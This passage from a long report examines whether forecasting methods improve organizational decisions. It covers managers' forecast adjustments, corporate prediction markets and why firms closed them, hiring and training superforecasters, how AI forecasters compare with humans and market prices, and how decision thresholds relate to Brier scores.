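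At companies that sell physical goods, software typically produces a sales forecast from past figures, and a manager then raises or lowers it to account for other information, such as a planned promotion. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 such forecasts from four companies for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009). In three of the four, the managers' changes improved accuracy on average.

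The improvement came mainly from large changes. Small ones often made the forecast worse, presumably because managers were tinkering without new information. Increases were much less likely than decreases to improve the forecast, and more often moved it in the wrong direction. Managers had valuable private information, but also a bias towards good news like the one in Google's market.

A firm can look for such patterns in its own records. SCDigest, a supply chain trade publication, recommends a method called forecast value added, which compares accuracy before and after each step in the forecasting process. It says that many steps make the forecast worse and that Intel uses the method extensively. Unlike a prediction market, the method needs no traders, only a saved copy of each version of the forecast.

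### Why firms closed markets that beat their experts

Yagudin and colleagues report that Hewlett-Packard's markets seem to have ended with the Caltech collaboration, and that Google's first market closed after its main advocates left the company. They are much more confident that firms fail to adopt markets than they are in any explanation for it. They argue that if markets were very useful, employees who changed jobs would have spread them to other firms.

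The cost of prizes cannot have been the problem, since Google spent $10,000 a quarter, Ford gave out a few $100 gift certificates and Koch paid nothing. Staff time costs more, because someone has to write the questions, maintain the software and persuade colleagues to trade. Yagudin and colleagues suggest that managers may not notice even a 20% improvement in their decisions and may drop the method after a trial. This fits sales forecasting particularly well, because Hewlett-Packard's markets cut the average error by about two percentage points and Intel's official forecasts had little error left to remove. Forecasting software has also improved since then, so a new market would compete with better forecasts than the markets in these studies did.

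Having few traders hurts accuracy less than one might expect. Koch's market was well calibrated with 57 people, and about 20 were enough to beat most of Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts. But a market may need some minimum number. Hewlett-Packard's last three markets had 12, 12 and 7 traders and missed by 49%, 53% and 10%, with no official forecasts to compare them with. Keeping traders interested is probably a bigger problem than starting with few, given how many of Google's traders left each quarter.

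Google took its questions from its quarterly goals and Koch took its from published statistics, which spared them much of the difficulty of writing questions. A firm without measurable goals would find this harder. Story argues that even clear questions may not cover what matters most, but that would be a reason never to start a market rather than to close one that was working.

The most direct evidence concerns politics. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers asked for a market to be shut down or limited after it had forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a debacle that they believe most readers would have heard of, though they cannot name it. They offer several reasons why a sensible manager might do this:

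- A market price puts a number on a project's prospects before the results are in, and an executive who expects disappointing results may prefer a vaguer measure.
- Managers may already know about the trouble, so the market would mainly spread the bad news among staff whose optimism keeps them working hard.
- A price that predicts the failure of a major project raises the insider-trading problem that Hanson described, and might force the firm to tell investors early. Google avoided this by running no markets on its advertising revenue.

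These four cases are anecdotes about unnamed firms, and nobody knows how many markets forecast bad news without managers objecting. At Google, for example, a senior executive joked about the traders' pessimism over the hiring goal and changed the plan. Politics is a good explanation for sudden closures but a poor one for markets that faded away, as Hewlett-Packard's did. Those seem to have depended on a few enthusiasts and to have had no department that would miss the forecasts. A market could end in either way even if it was more accurate than the firm's experts.

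The published record probably makes corporate markets look better than they are. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* criticizes many studies for being small or comparing markets with weak alternatives, which is true of several of those above. Many of the researchers also had ties to the firms. Chen worked at Hewlett-Packard and Hopman at Intel, and Cowgill helped to create Google's first market before he became an economist. Yagudin and colleagues add that academics have reason to make their subject sound promising and seldom write up why they abandoned it. They considered an internal Microsoft document more candid about the drawbacks. Firms whose markets failed also have little reason to share their data.

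The missing cases may not all be failures, though. Senior managers limited or closed four markets because they disliked the forecasts, and at least one of those forecasts was right.

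## What happened when organizations hired or trained skilled forecasters

Corporate prediction markets rely on existing employees, but an organization can also hire people with good public records or teach its own staff to forecast. Public accounts of this work don't include scores for forecasters with strong public records on an organization's own questions, although companies have sold both services for long enough that there should be good evidence on whether public accuracy carries over.

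| Forecasters | Subject | Internal questions? | Accuracy figures given | Who describes the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters working for Good Judgment's clients | Whatever the client asks | Unknown | None for client questions | The seller |
| Outside forecasters working for Google DeepMind | How future AI systems would do on the company's tests | Partly | None | The seller |
| Contestants who might get a job at the hedge fund Bridgewater | Business, markets and world events | No | Contest rankings only | The fund and the contest's host |
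| 81 British officials | Delivery and outcomes in the near future | Unclear | A ranking of the officials | The organizer |
| 2,000 users of Cosmic Bazaar, a British government platform | Science and technology, among other things | Not the published ones | None | A partner platform |
| Employees of the video-streaming company Twitch | Their own projects | Yes | None | The employee who ran the program |

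### Paid forecasters

Good Judgment says its superforecasters have sometimes identified the likely outcome on "complex global questions" hundreds of days before other forecasters. This is evidence of skill on public affairs, not on decisions inside organizations. The company is the only source on its client work.

Good Judgment also trains clients' staff, in sessions ranging from a two-hour lecture to the equivalent of a full day, and its *Who are the Superforecasters?* offers organizations a private version of its forecasting platform. Clients who use the platform for internal questions probably have records that would settle much of this debate. They have good reasons to keep those records private, since a forecast about a takeover or a new drug could help a competitor. If the results were excellent, Good Judgment would presumably like to publish at least an average score, but it would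 need its clients' consent, so the lack of published scores is weak evidence either way.

The best-known commission came from Google DeepMind, which had written a set of tests of what AI systems can do. According to the Swift Centre's *Client Case Studies*, the company asked the centre to forecast how future systems would perform on these tests and whether such abilities would make AI a more important global issue. The first question is partly internal because DeepMind knew its own tests better than anyone, but the results would also depend on progress across the industry.

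The Swift Centre chose strong forecasters who also had experience of AI, which was sensible because superforecasters elsewhere had badly underestimated AI progress. DeepMind's staff could read the forecasters' analysis as they worked and ask them questions. This may have given the forecasters some of the company's private knowledge, and skilled forecasters should do best when they have such information. DeepMind included the forecasts in a paper, but the Swift Centre, the only source for this account, doesn't say how accurate they have been. In 2026 a member of the centre said it was also advising a British minister's team on a central part of its policy, but that the details were confidential.

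Few institutions buy forecasts from skilled forecasters, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post. The buyer has to find the forecasters, agree with them on exactly what the question means, and wait weeks for an answer that may cost tens of thousands of dollars. Then the buyer has to convince colleagues that the answer is worth something. Their doubts are reasonable if the only evidence is the forecasters' good record on elections and wars.

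### Hiring through public contests

Bridgewater Associates, which invests according to its view of the world economy, has used forecasting contests on Metaculus to find staff. After the first, which had $25,000 in prizes, the fund reviewed the results alongside contestants' résumés, according to Metaculus' *Bridgewater Forecasting Contest 2024* (2024). Several contestants from that round got interviews and internship offers, according to *Get in the Game*, Bridgewater's student flyer for the 2025 contest. The prize money rose to $30,000 in 2026, and Metaculus' *Bridgewater Contest* reports that the fund made several offers to top forecasters after the previous round.

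The questions in Bridgewater's forecasting contests were all public. Contestants in 2025 forecast Bitcoin prices and SpaceX launches, and one question Bridgewater published for 2026 was whether AI companies would lay off at least 200 people by mid-March. An investor's daily work is much closer to such questions than a product manager's is, so Bridgewater is a favorable case for transfer. But neither the fund nor Metaculus has said whether the people hired through the contests forecast better than the fund's other recruits. The fund has kept running the contests, which suggests it finds them useful, though publicity among students might be reason enough to continue.

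A contest that lasts about two months is also a noisy test of skill, and its prizes can encourage exaggerated forecasts. If only the top few contestants win money, someone who thinks an event is 70% likely may do better to say 95%. The exaggerated forecast scores worse on average but gives a better chance of finishing first, and nobody loses money by finishing last. A firm that hires the top finishers may therefore hire some people who exaggerated their forecasts and got lucky.

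Bridgewater also ran a contest in which entrants predicted how a turn towards protectionism would reshape the global economy. Bhandari reported for Reuters that the firm chose five finalists, who could win $25,000 awards and possibly a job. Nobody can quickly score predictions this broad, so the judges presumably chose people for their reasoning.

Story nearly always advises organizations against internal tournaments, but he makes an exception for finding talent. In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments to organisations*, he suggests using tournaments to build a pool of skilled forecasters whom leaders can consult in a crisis. He would then have these forecasters explain their thinking on one large topic, such as whether Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, through many smaller questions and written comments. He acknowledges that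 the Swift Centre sells this kind of work.

### Forecasting inside the British government

In 2019 the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that began as a British government unit, asked 81 officials to give probabilities on questions about near-future delivery and outcomes. It ranked them by accuracy and named the top five "superforecasters". Two of the five worked for BIT, one as an HR coordinator.

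The title was premature, since BIT awarded it after a single exercise, while the Good Judgment Project waited a full season. BIT planned to update the ranking after five more questions. It also didn't compare the officials with anyone else, such as the departments' own planners, so the ranking shows only how the officials did relative to each other.

BIT then appealed to departments for internal questions that mattered to them, such as when an essential IT upgrade would work, how many people would sign up to a flagship program, or how many staff would leave an overstretched team in the next six months. In early 2020, BIT was still looking for such questions.

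The prime minister's office in Downing Street created a forecasting operation and later disbanded it. Its questions and scores are not public. Story recalls that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser early in the pandemic, found that some of the most useful material he received explained what was going on rather than forecasting what would happen. During an outbreak, ministers need to know how the virus spreads and what they can do about it, as well as the likely number of cases.

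Cosmic Bazaar is much larger. INFER (2023), a forecasting platform that supports the US government, reported that Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters from 41 British government departments and several allied countries. The head of the profession of intelligence assessment ran it to make the British government's analysis more rigorous. The two platforms agreed to post identical questions on subjects such as biofuels and AI, so that officials and a more open crowd would forecast the same events separately.

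INFER said the platforms would look for trends, disagreements and early warnings. It did not mention comparing their accuracy, which could have provided a second comparison like the one between the Good Judgment Project and the classified US market. The questions were also public, and officials may have had little private information about them. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) advertised for a supplier of crowd forecasting software for "high priority questions". Officials evidently still wanted such forecasts, but this does not show how accurate the earlier ones had been.

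### Teaching employees to forecast

The fullest account of training aimed at internal questions comes from Twitch, which Amazon owns. *How Organizations Can Learn To Make Better Predictions* (Hernandez, 2017) describes a course that Hernandez gave to more than 200 Twitch employees. They first estimated facts about the company, such as the share of its viewing that came from mobile devices, by giving a range they were 80% sure contained the answer. They saw the right answer immediately, so they soon learned whether their ranges were too narrow. Then they forecast the cost and completion dates of their own projects.

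Ninety-six percent of the employees who took the course said they would recommend it to a colleague, but Hernandez gives no figures on whether their forecasts of projects improved.

His main example is a feature that let offline broadcasters automatically show other people's channels. He forecast a 70% chance that 15% of Twitch's most important broadcasters would use it within eight weeks of work on it, and an engineer forecast a 70% chance of building it in eight weeks of engineering time. These forecasts helped him persuade the company to build the feature, and more than half of those broadcasters eventually used it. One success can't show that the 70% forecasts were accurate, and the people who made them were also working to make them come true.

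*Flash Forecasting* (Hernandez, 2016) explains how to get such forecasts from project leaders. The leader names a goal and lowers it until missing it would be a surprise, which Hernandez takes to mean a 60% to 80% chance of meeting it. He suggests checking later whether at least three out of five 70% forecasts came true. However, a leader whose 70% forecasts come true only half the time would pass this check half the time, so the check would miss much of the optimism that Hernandez considers typical of beginners.

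Hernandez also teaches leaders to give their own forecast first, explain their reasons and then ask their teams for forecasts. This may make it easier for staff to speak, but it also encourages them to repeat the boss's number. Averaging forecasts works best when people make different mistakes, so a firm would do better to collect the team's forecasts before the leader gives one.

In reply to a forum question by Eevee (2023), *Have you tried to bring forecasting techniques to your company?*, Simon Newstead wrote that his venture capital fund had taught itself forecasting by studying three books and practicing on Metaculus. The fund then started to estimate probabilities for several possible outcomes of each investment instead of scoring only the most likely one. The main problem was that longer analysis left less time to find new companies and kept founders waiting for an answer. Newstead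 did not report any forecasting scores.

There is much better evidence about training on public questions. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned volunteers to either no training or training that took at most an hour. Trained forecasters had better Brier scores in all four seasons, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. A 10% improvement would turn a Brier score of 0.20 into 0.18. Hernandez told colleagues that Tetlock's instructions could improve accuracy by more than 14%, which is higher than any of these four results.

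The gain from training lasted throughout each nine-month season. The project offered a revised course every year, so it is unclear how long the gain would last without a refresher. People who had already taken part for a year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, so experience was not a substitute for training.

Looking up base rates seems to have been the most useful lesson. Trained forecasters tended to be more accurate when they said they had used this method, whereas lessons on political science made no clear difference. This is encouraging for firms because they have records of their own past projects. Hernandez reports a conversation in which a Twitch employee promised to finish a project that quarter, then remembered that similar ones had taken a full month and that another project had priority. The new estimate was an 80% chance of finishing by the end of June.

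But training may have helped less than it first appeared. In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the project's first two seasons. Volunteers could choose which questions to answer and when, so some may have looked skilled because they picked easy questions or forecast late. After accounting for these choices, the researchers found that the benefits of training and teamwork shrank, disappeared or in some cases reversed. Superforecasters also differed from other participants in these choices, which makes it harder to say what their skill consists of.

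Mellers, in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, replies to her critics that good forecasters need to know which questions to answer and when. She proposes a joint study with them in which everyone would forecast every question during the same period, but only some people would receive training or work in teams.

The critics' version of the test is more relevant to an organization, because a project manager usually can't choose an easier project to forecast, and a firm wants to know about a delay before it becomes obvious. Mellers's point is still partly valid, since an employee who declines to forecast an unfamiliar subject shows good judgment. An hour of training costs so little that a firm could reasonably try it even if the true gain is only a few percent.

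### Finding superforecasters in a small pool

The Good Judgment Project had thousands of volunteers, far more than most firms could recruit from their own staff. In *Superforecasting reality check*, Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues (2020) tested whether a much smaller group would be enough. They recruited 314 people from one EU country, mainly from universities and the public sector, and ran a tournament from November 2016 to July 2017. Anyone who answered at least 11 of the 14 questions earned a free project management course worth €650. Even so, 119 people dropped out or answered too few.

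The researchers used the first six questions to identify likely superforecasters and the other eight to confirm them. To qualify, a person had to rank in the top 2% on at least five of the first six questions and at least six of the last eight. Three people passed the first stage, and two of them passed the second. With a looser cutoff of the top 25%, 38 of a possible 49 people passed both stages.

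Katsagounos and colleagues conclude that a small organization could find its own superforecasters in less than a year. They calculate that luck alone would almost never produce even one. But this calculation treats the questions as unrelated, and a fixed habit, such as always predicting no change, could also put the same person near the top every time. For example, one question was whether the United States would ask to leave the UN climate convention by the end of May 2017. It didn't, so anyone who said 0% on the first day got a perfect score.

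Suppose three of the 14 events happened, one in the first stage and two in the second. Someone who answered 0% to every question would have a perfect score on the other 11, enough to qualify as a superforecaster. Their average Brier score over all 14 would be 0.21, barely better than always answering 50%. Ranking people by their average score over all the questions would avoid this problem.

The published numbers also conflict. The published total is 2,100 forecasts, but if 195 people each answered at least 11 questions, they made at least 2,145, and more than 3,000 at the reported average of 1.42 forecasts per person per question.

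Participants in the top 25% were more likely to follow the news daily, read sources in English and have long work experience. Of those with 16 to 20 years of experience, 40% reached this group, compared with about 8% of those with none. Following the news in English would help people forecast treaties and elections, but it is less likely to help them predict whether a firm's software will pass its tests.

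The study also tested longer training. Everyone received the Good Judgment Project's 40-minute training, and a randomly chosen group received 20 more minutes on breaking problems into parts and comparing them with similar past cases. Each group produced one superforecaster. Of the 109 people with the extra training, 22 reached the top 25%, compared with 14 of the 86 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The abstract nonetheless describes this as preliminary evidence that extra training helps.

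Katsagounos and colleagues cite Hernandez's article as an example of how well such training works in a company, although the article contains no accuracy results. Their participants came from many workplaces and answered only geopolitical questions, so the study doesn't show whether the two superforecasters would have forecast their employers' projects well.

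## Do AI forecasters' public scores carry over to other questions?

An organization that finds superforecasters too slow or expensive can now use an AI system. The best systems score about as well as top human forecasters on public questions, but part of their score comes from information, especially market prices, that isn't available for an organization's internal questions.

### Level with top forecasters on public questions

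Several AI systems are statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). Less than a year earlier, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger noted in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, while Cowen expected one or two years.

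Cassi AI built the leading system, which breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. If the system were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%, which is weaker evidence that they match the superforecasters.

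Good Judgment objected in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the human forecasts in the comparison date from July 2024. The superforecasters answered only once and mostly alone, whereas they usually work in teams and revise their forecasts. The institute admits that extrapolating from those answers to newer questions gets less reliable with time. It promised a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026 but does not appear to have published one by early December.

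Metaculus avoids this problem by having ten professional forecasters answer new questions each season. In summer 2026, the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten (p = 0.935).

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
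|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, one point corresponds to a difference of roughly 1% between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. In summer 2026, if the professionals gave the actual outcome 70%, the bots would typically have given it 69.8%. A year earlier, the bots would have given it about 57%.

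These results are for the best bots only. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points in the summer, and four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot. An organization therefore has to choose its system carefully, and public rankings seem to help. In the spring, Metaculus picked its ten bots by their results on questions that the professionals did not answer, and those ten nearly matched the professionals on the 99 that the professionals did answer.

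Other rankings need more care. One of Metaculus's own bots finished 33rd of 1,130 in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open contest. *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's review of such results, reports that it was only 33rd of 54 among participants who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. AI agents have improved since. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by de Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, notes that five of them were in the top ten of the summer Cup in late August.

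### How much the market price contributes

ForecastBench draws half of its questions from datasets and half from forecasting platforms. Software writes the dataset questions from templates, using series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. A typical question might be whether a share price will be higher in a month. The market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and a platform run by RAND, and they cover one-off events as well as statistics. The institute considers the market questions a better test of human-like judgment, since an AI system can answer many dataset questions by calculating a base rate from a long record.

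Good Judgment has changed its mind about market questions. In April 2026, it called them the category closest to its clients' needs. At the time, superforecasters led the best AI system on these questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index. In July, after Cassi's system had overtaken the superforecasters, Good Judgment complained that some market questions were really dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It is right about that example, but it could have made the same complaint in April.

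The bigger problem is that ForecastBench shows entrants a crowd's answer to each market question, in the form of the platform's price or forecast ten days before entries are due. The superforecasters saw it too. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) works out how much this number helps, partly from runs in which the institute gave its own models the same questions with and without it.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
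|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| The institute's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The institute's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.93 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The institute's models would thus have done better by copying the market price than by making their own forecasts. Dominus also compared 527 entrants with the market and found 442 significantly less accurate. None was clearly more accurate once he corrected for running 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the market when he tested each alone, but he would expect about two entrants to do that by luck.

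The count of 442 slightly exaggerates the failure. Dominus says these entrants did worse than the price they were shown, but he compared them with the price on the day entries were due, which was ten days newer and had a better Brier score (0.077 against 0.084). The 527 also include models from 2024 and probably some that never received a price. A fairer figure is that 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than a copy of the older price.

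About half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, so they were nearly settled when ForecastBench used them. Copying the market price works very well on such questions, but a firm rarely needs a forecaster for them.

A user who can already see the market price would want an AI forecast to add information to it, not just match it. Researchers at Vaticinus, who build forecasting systems, tried to measure this added information in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026). They estimated the chance of each event from the price alone, then from the price and an AI forecast together, and checked how much the second estimate improved on the first. Their data covered 25 rounds of ForecastBench and 370,972 forecasts.

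Adding an AI forecast raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1% on average (about 0.001 nats), for example from 70% to 70.1%. Adding a superforecaster's forecast raised it by about 9%, for example from 70% to 77%. Models from 2026 added no more than models from 2024.

The human figure is much less certain than the AI one because it comes from a single round with 56 market questions. On those questions the lead over the models was only just distinguishable from zero. Some of the superforecasters' lead may also reflect fresher news, since they forecast ten days after ForecastBench recorded the market price. The Vaticinus researchers, who seem to have used that older price, give the market a Brier score of 0.131, against 0.087 for the superforecasters' median. Dominus used the price on the day the superforecasters forecast and found 0.100 against 0.083 on nearly the same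 questions, a lead less than half as large.

Most of the AI forecasts in the Vaticinus study came from ordinary models that the institute ran with standard prompts. Outside teams' systems, which do their own research, added about three times as much as those models did, but nearly all of that came from one round. The study therefore provides little evidence about the best system of mid-2026, which barely appears in the data.

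Two other comparisons found AI level with markets. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), leading models had about the same Brier scores as Kalshi prices and were better calibrated, but 76% of the events were sports. According to Good Judgment, a Financial Times test found that an AI system matched the market on US interest rate decisions. For one meeting, according to the system's own explanation, it had relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, but it also sells their interest rate forecasts.

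### What is left without a price

Nobody outside a firm trades on whether its unannounced product will ship by June. The closest substitutes are the project manager's date, the official sales forecast and the price in a small internal market. An AI system that relies heavily on whatever number it receives would mostly repeat the manager's date, however optimistic it was. At Google, where employees were far too optimistic about deadlines, this would have produced a poor forecast that appeared to have independent support.

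The score of 51.5 probably understates what AI can do without a price. The institute told Dominus that its own models lack the tools and software that outside entrants use. A system that can search the news should do better, at least on questions the news covers.

Metaculus's tournaments are better evidence, because Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. They also include questions about companies, such as two from the spring on how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Employees at either firm could have treated these as internal questions. But outsiders can read analysts' estimates of Tesla's deliveries and press reports about OpenAI's plans, and can sometimes find a price on another platform. Good results on such questions show that AI can forecast companies that journalists and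 investors follow closely, but not that it can forecast a project nobody has reported on.

Bots may also apply habits that suit public questions to questions inside organizations. Metaculus tells its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. On the product launch, a bot could take the status quo to mean that the product hasn't shipped and lean towards predicting a delay, which would have helped at Google. But it could also take it to mean that the project is still on plan, and then it would repeat the team's optimism.

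AI forecasters look more promising on internal questions about numbers. Whether next month's sales will beat this month's is much like a dataset question, and the firm can supply its past sales figures. In July, seventeen AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the institute's preliminary list of dataset results. In the spring tournament, the bots beat Metaculus's professionals by 3.47 points on questions with numerical answers, though there were only 21 of these, and lost by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions.

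But a firm with good sales records probably already has forecasting software, and an AI system has to beat that. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the evidence for such systems mixed and reports that in some tests, removing the language model left accuracy unchanged or improved it. A better general model may not help either. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), Merrill, Lee and Karger found that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster but might suddenly change course. They mention finance and epidemiology, but user numbers for a popular new product can behave the same way.

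### Conditional questions

Managers often ask conditional questions, such as what will happen if they delay a launch. Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025, and that the systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The systems sometimes seemed to misunderstand what was being asked. Alexander gives no scores.

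AI forecasters have improved a lot since then, and nobody has published a newer result. People at the institute told Alexander in November 2026 that they expected AI to improve gradually at conditional forecasting. They thought it was still worse at this than top superforecasters, and would not guess whether it was better than an average intelligent person. They expected results from a new test in a few months.

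A forecaster who answers a conditional question perfectly can still mislead a manager. Suppose half of a firm's products have a serious fault. A faulty product sells 20,000 units in its first year if it launches in June and 30,000 if the firm delays the launch until September to fix it. A sound one sells 50,000 either way. If managers delay only the faulty products, the correct forecast is 50,000 units for a June launch and 30,000 for a September one. Delay seems to reduce sales by 20,000, but it adds 10,000 for a faulty product and makes no difference for a sound one. Hanson's pair of markets on the two dates could mislead managers in the same way.

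FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes an AI product meant to avoid this. FutureSearch limits it to decisions that one person will make soon and cannot easily reverse, and for which the forecaster has the full context. The last condition is probably the most important, because a forecaster who already knows about the fault learns nothing new about the product from the manager's decision to delay. FutureSearch, which sells the product, says it has validated the method.

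Another approach is to forecast every combination of the decision and the facts that might influence it, then compare cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask of a person but may be practical for an AI system. Alexander knows of at least one company that does something like this, but of no study of how well it works. Nobody can observe what would have happened after the other decision, so *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests forecasters on a computer strategy game that can be replayed with one thing changed.

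### Private data

No published study appears to have scored AI forecasters on a company's private data, such as its project files, sales pipeline or experiment results, so companies that sell AI forecasts have to argue from public results. For example, Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* argues from ForecastBench results that AI prediction will work on private data too.

There is a reasonable argument for expecting AI forecasters' public scores to carry over to questions inside organizations. De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage is the amount it can read and analyze, since it can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one Metaculus question, Preseen's agent worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A system like that could read every bug report and supplier email on a project, which no hired superforecaster would have time to do. It would then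 have both forecasting skill and many of the facts that insiders know.

An AI system's accuracy would still depend heavily on what the documents contain. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a small AI model trained for forecasting that was right 86% to 94% of the time when the news articles supplied with a question mentioned the correct answer, but only 26% to 33% of the time when they did not. Part of this gap may arise because journalists tend to mention likely outcomes, so those questions were easier. But the gap suggests that an AI system would forecast the launch far better if somebody had written down that the test failed.

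The only report on questions that organizations have paid to have answered comes from Good Judgment. The company says AI models have not matched its superforecasters in its client work, but it calls the sample small and gives no scores. It would also lose business if AI models did match them.

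## Do more accurate forecasts lead to better decisions?

Even if a forecaster's accuracy on public questions carries over fully to a firm's internal questions, the firm's decisions may not improve. A better forecast changes a decision only if it moves the probability past the point at which the firm would act differently. Two forecasters can therefore lead the firm to the same decisions despite very different accuracy scores, or to opposite decisions despite nearly equal scores.

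### When to act on a forecast

An organization's decision threshold is the probability at which it would switch from one action to another. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, derive it for users of weather forecasts. Someone who ignores a threat with probability *p* and loss *L* expects to lose *pL*. If preventing the loss costs *C*, acting is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If an inspection costs 1 and a missed machine failure costs 20, the threshold is 1/20, so the firm should inspect any machine with more than a 5% chance of failing.

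The rule assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If inspectors spot only half the faults, an inspection saves 10 on average when a machine is about to fail, and the threshold rises to 10%. The firm also has to measure the cost and the loss in the same units, which is harder when the loss is a customer's trust.

One forecast may inform several decisions with different thresholds. If the chance of a late product launch is 30%, a sales manager may already want to warn customers, while a finance director might postpone the advertising only if the chance passes 60%.

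### The Brier score as an average over decisions

The same reasoning gives the cost of each mistake. If the loss is 1, a firm with threshold *t* pays *t* to act. A false alarm therefore costs *t*, and a miss costs 1 − *t* because the firm loses 1 but saves the *t* it would have spent on acting.

Now give the same forecast, *x*, to firms with every possible threshold between 0 and 1. Those with thresholds below *x* act and the others do not. If the event doesn't happen, every firm that acted had a false alarm. If it does happen, every firm that did nothing had a miss. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) adds up these costs over all thresholds and doubles them:

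Event does not happen: 2 ∫₀ˣ *t* d*t* = *x*²

Event happens: 2 ∫ₓ¹ (1 − *t*) d*t* = (1 − *x*)²

These are the squared errors that make up the Brier score. The score is therefore twice the average loss from the mistakes a forecaster would cause if every threshold were equally common. The logarithmic rule that Metaculus uses also averages over thresholds, but *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that it gives much more weight to those near 0% and 100%. A threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%, so the two rules can rank the same forecasters differently.

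Weighting all thresholds equally suits a weather service, whose users range from gardeners who can cheaply cover their plants to governors who might have to evacuate a city. Palmer and Richardson measure a forecast's value to each user on a scale from 0, for someone who knows only how common the event is, to 1, for someone with perfect foresight. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1966 that this value, averaged over all thresholds, equals a standard skill measure based on the Brier score. Palmer and Richardson use a related score, which also averages over different amounts of rain, to estimate that the value of the European weather center's probability forecasts doubled in about 15 years. If perfect forecasts would save the European economy €100 billion, that improvement would raise the savings from €10 billion to €20 billion. For a large and varied public, better average accuracy means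 better decisions, provided people follow the rule.

A single firm may have only a few thresholds, perhaps 5% for inspecting machines and 40% for delaying a launch. Forecast errors that would change decisions only at other thresholds don't hurt the firm, although they count in the public ranking. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes the Brier curve, a graph of the loss at each threshold. The area under the curve is the Brier score, but a firm can look only at the losses at its own thresholds.

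### A worse score and better advice

Suppose forecasters A and B both answer 200 questions, and in 100 of them the event happens 50 times. A says 80% for half of these 100 and 20% for the rest, and is well calibrated, since 40 events happen in the first group and 10 in the second. B cannot tell the two groups apart and says 50% every time.

Each of the other 100 questions is about whether a particular machine will fail, and five of the machines do. A gives every machine a 2% chance of failing. B gives a 10% chance to 50 machines, including all five that fail, and 0% to the other 50.

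| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score on the even-odds questions | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| Brier score on the machines | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Brier score on all 200 questions | 0.104 | 0.148 |
| Cost of following the advice on the machines | 100 | 50 |

Lower Brier scores are better, so a ranking would put A well ahead. But A's 2% forecast is below the 5% threshold, so a firm that follows A inspects nothing and pays 20 for each of the five failures, or 100 in total. A firm that follows B pays 1 for each of 50 inspections and catches every fault. A's advice saves the firm nothing, because inspecting every machine would also have cost 100. With perfect foresight the firm would have spent 5, so B's advice achieves just over half of the possible saving.

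Scoring the two forecasters on the machines alone would hardly have helped, because their Brier scores there are almost equal. Their advice differs only at thresholds below 10%, which make up a tenth of the range the Brier score averages over.

B's advantage disappears if a missed failure costs 8. The threshold for inspecting is then 12.5%, neither forecaster's estimates lead to an inspection, and the firm loses 40 either way. On the even-odds questions, A is the better adviser. If acting costs 1 and prevents a loss of 2, following A costs 70 and following B costs 100. The firm would do best to ask A about the even-odds questions and B about failures, but an overall ranking would not show this. The Brier score also counts every question equally, although one of a firm's decisions may be worth a thousand times as much as another.

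### Similar accuracy and different costs

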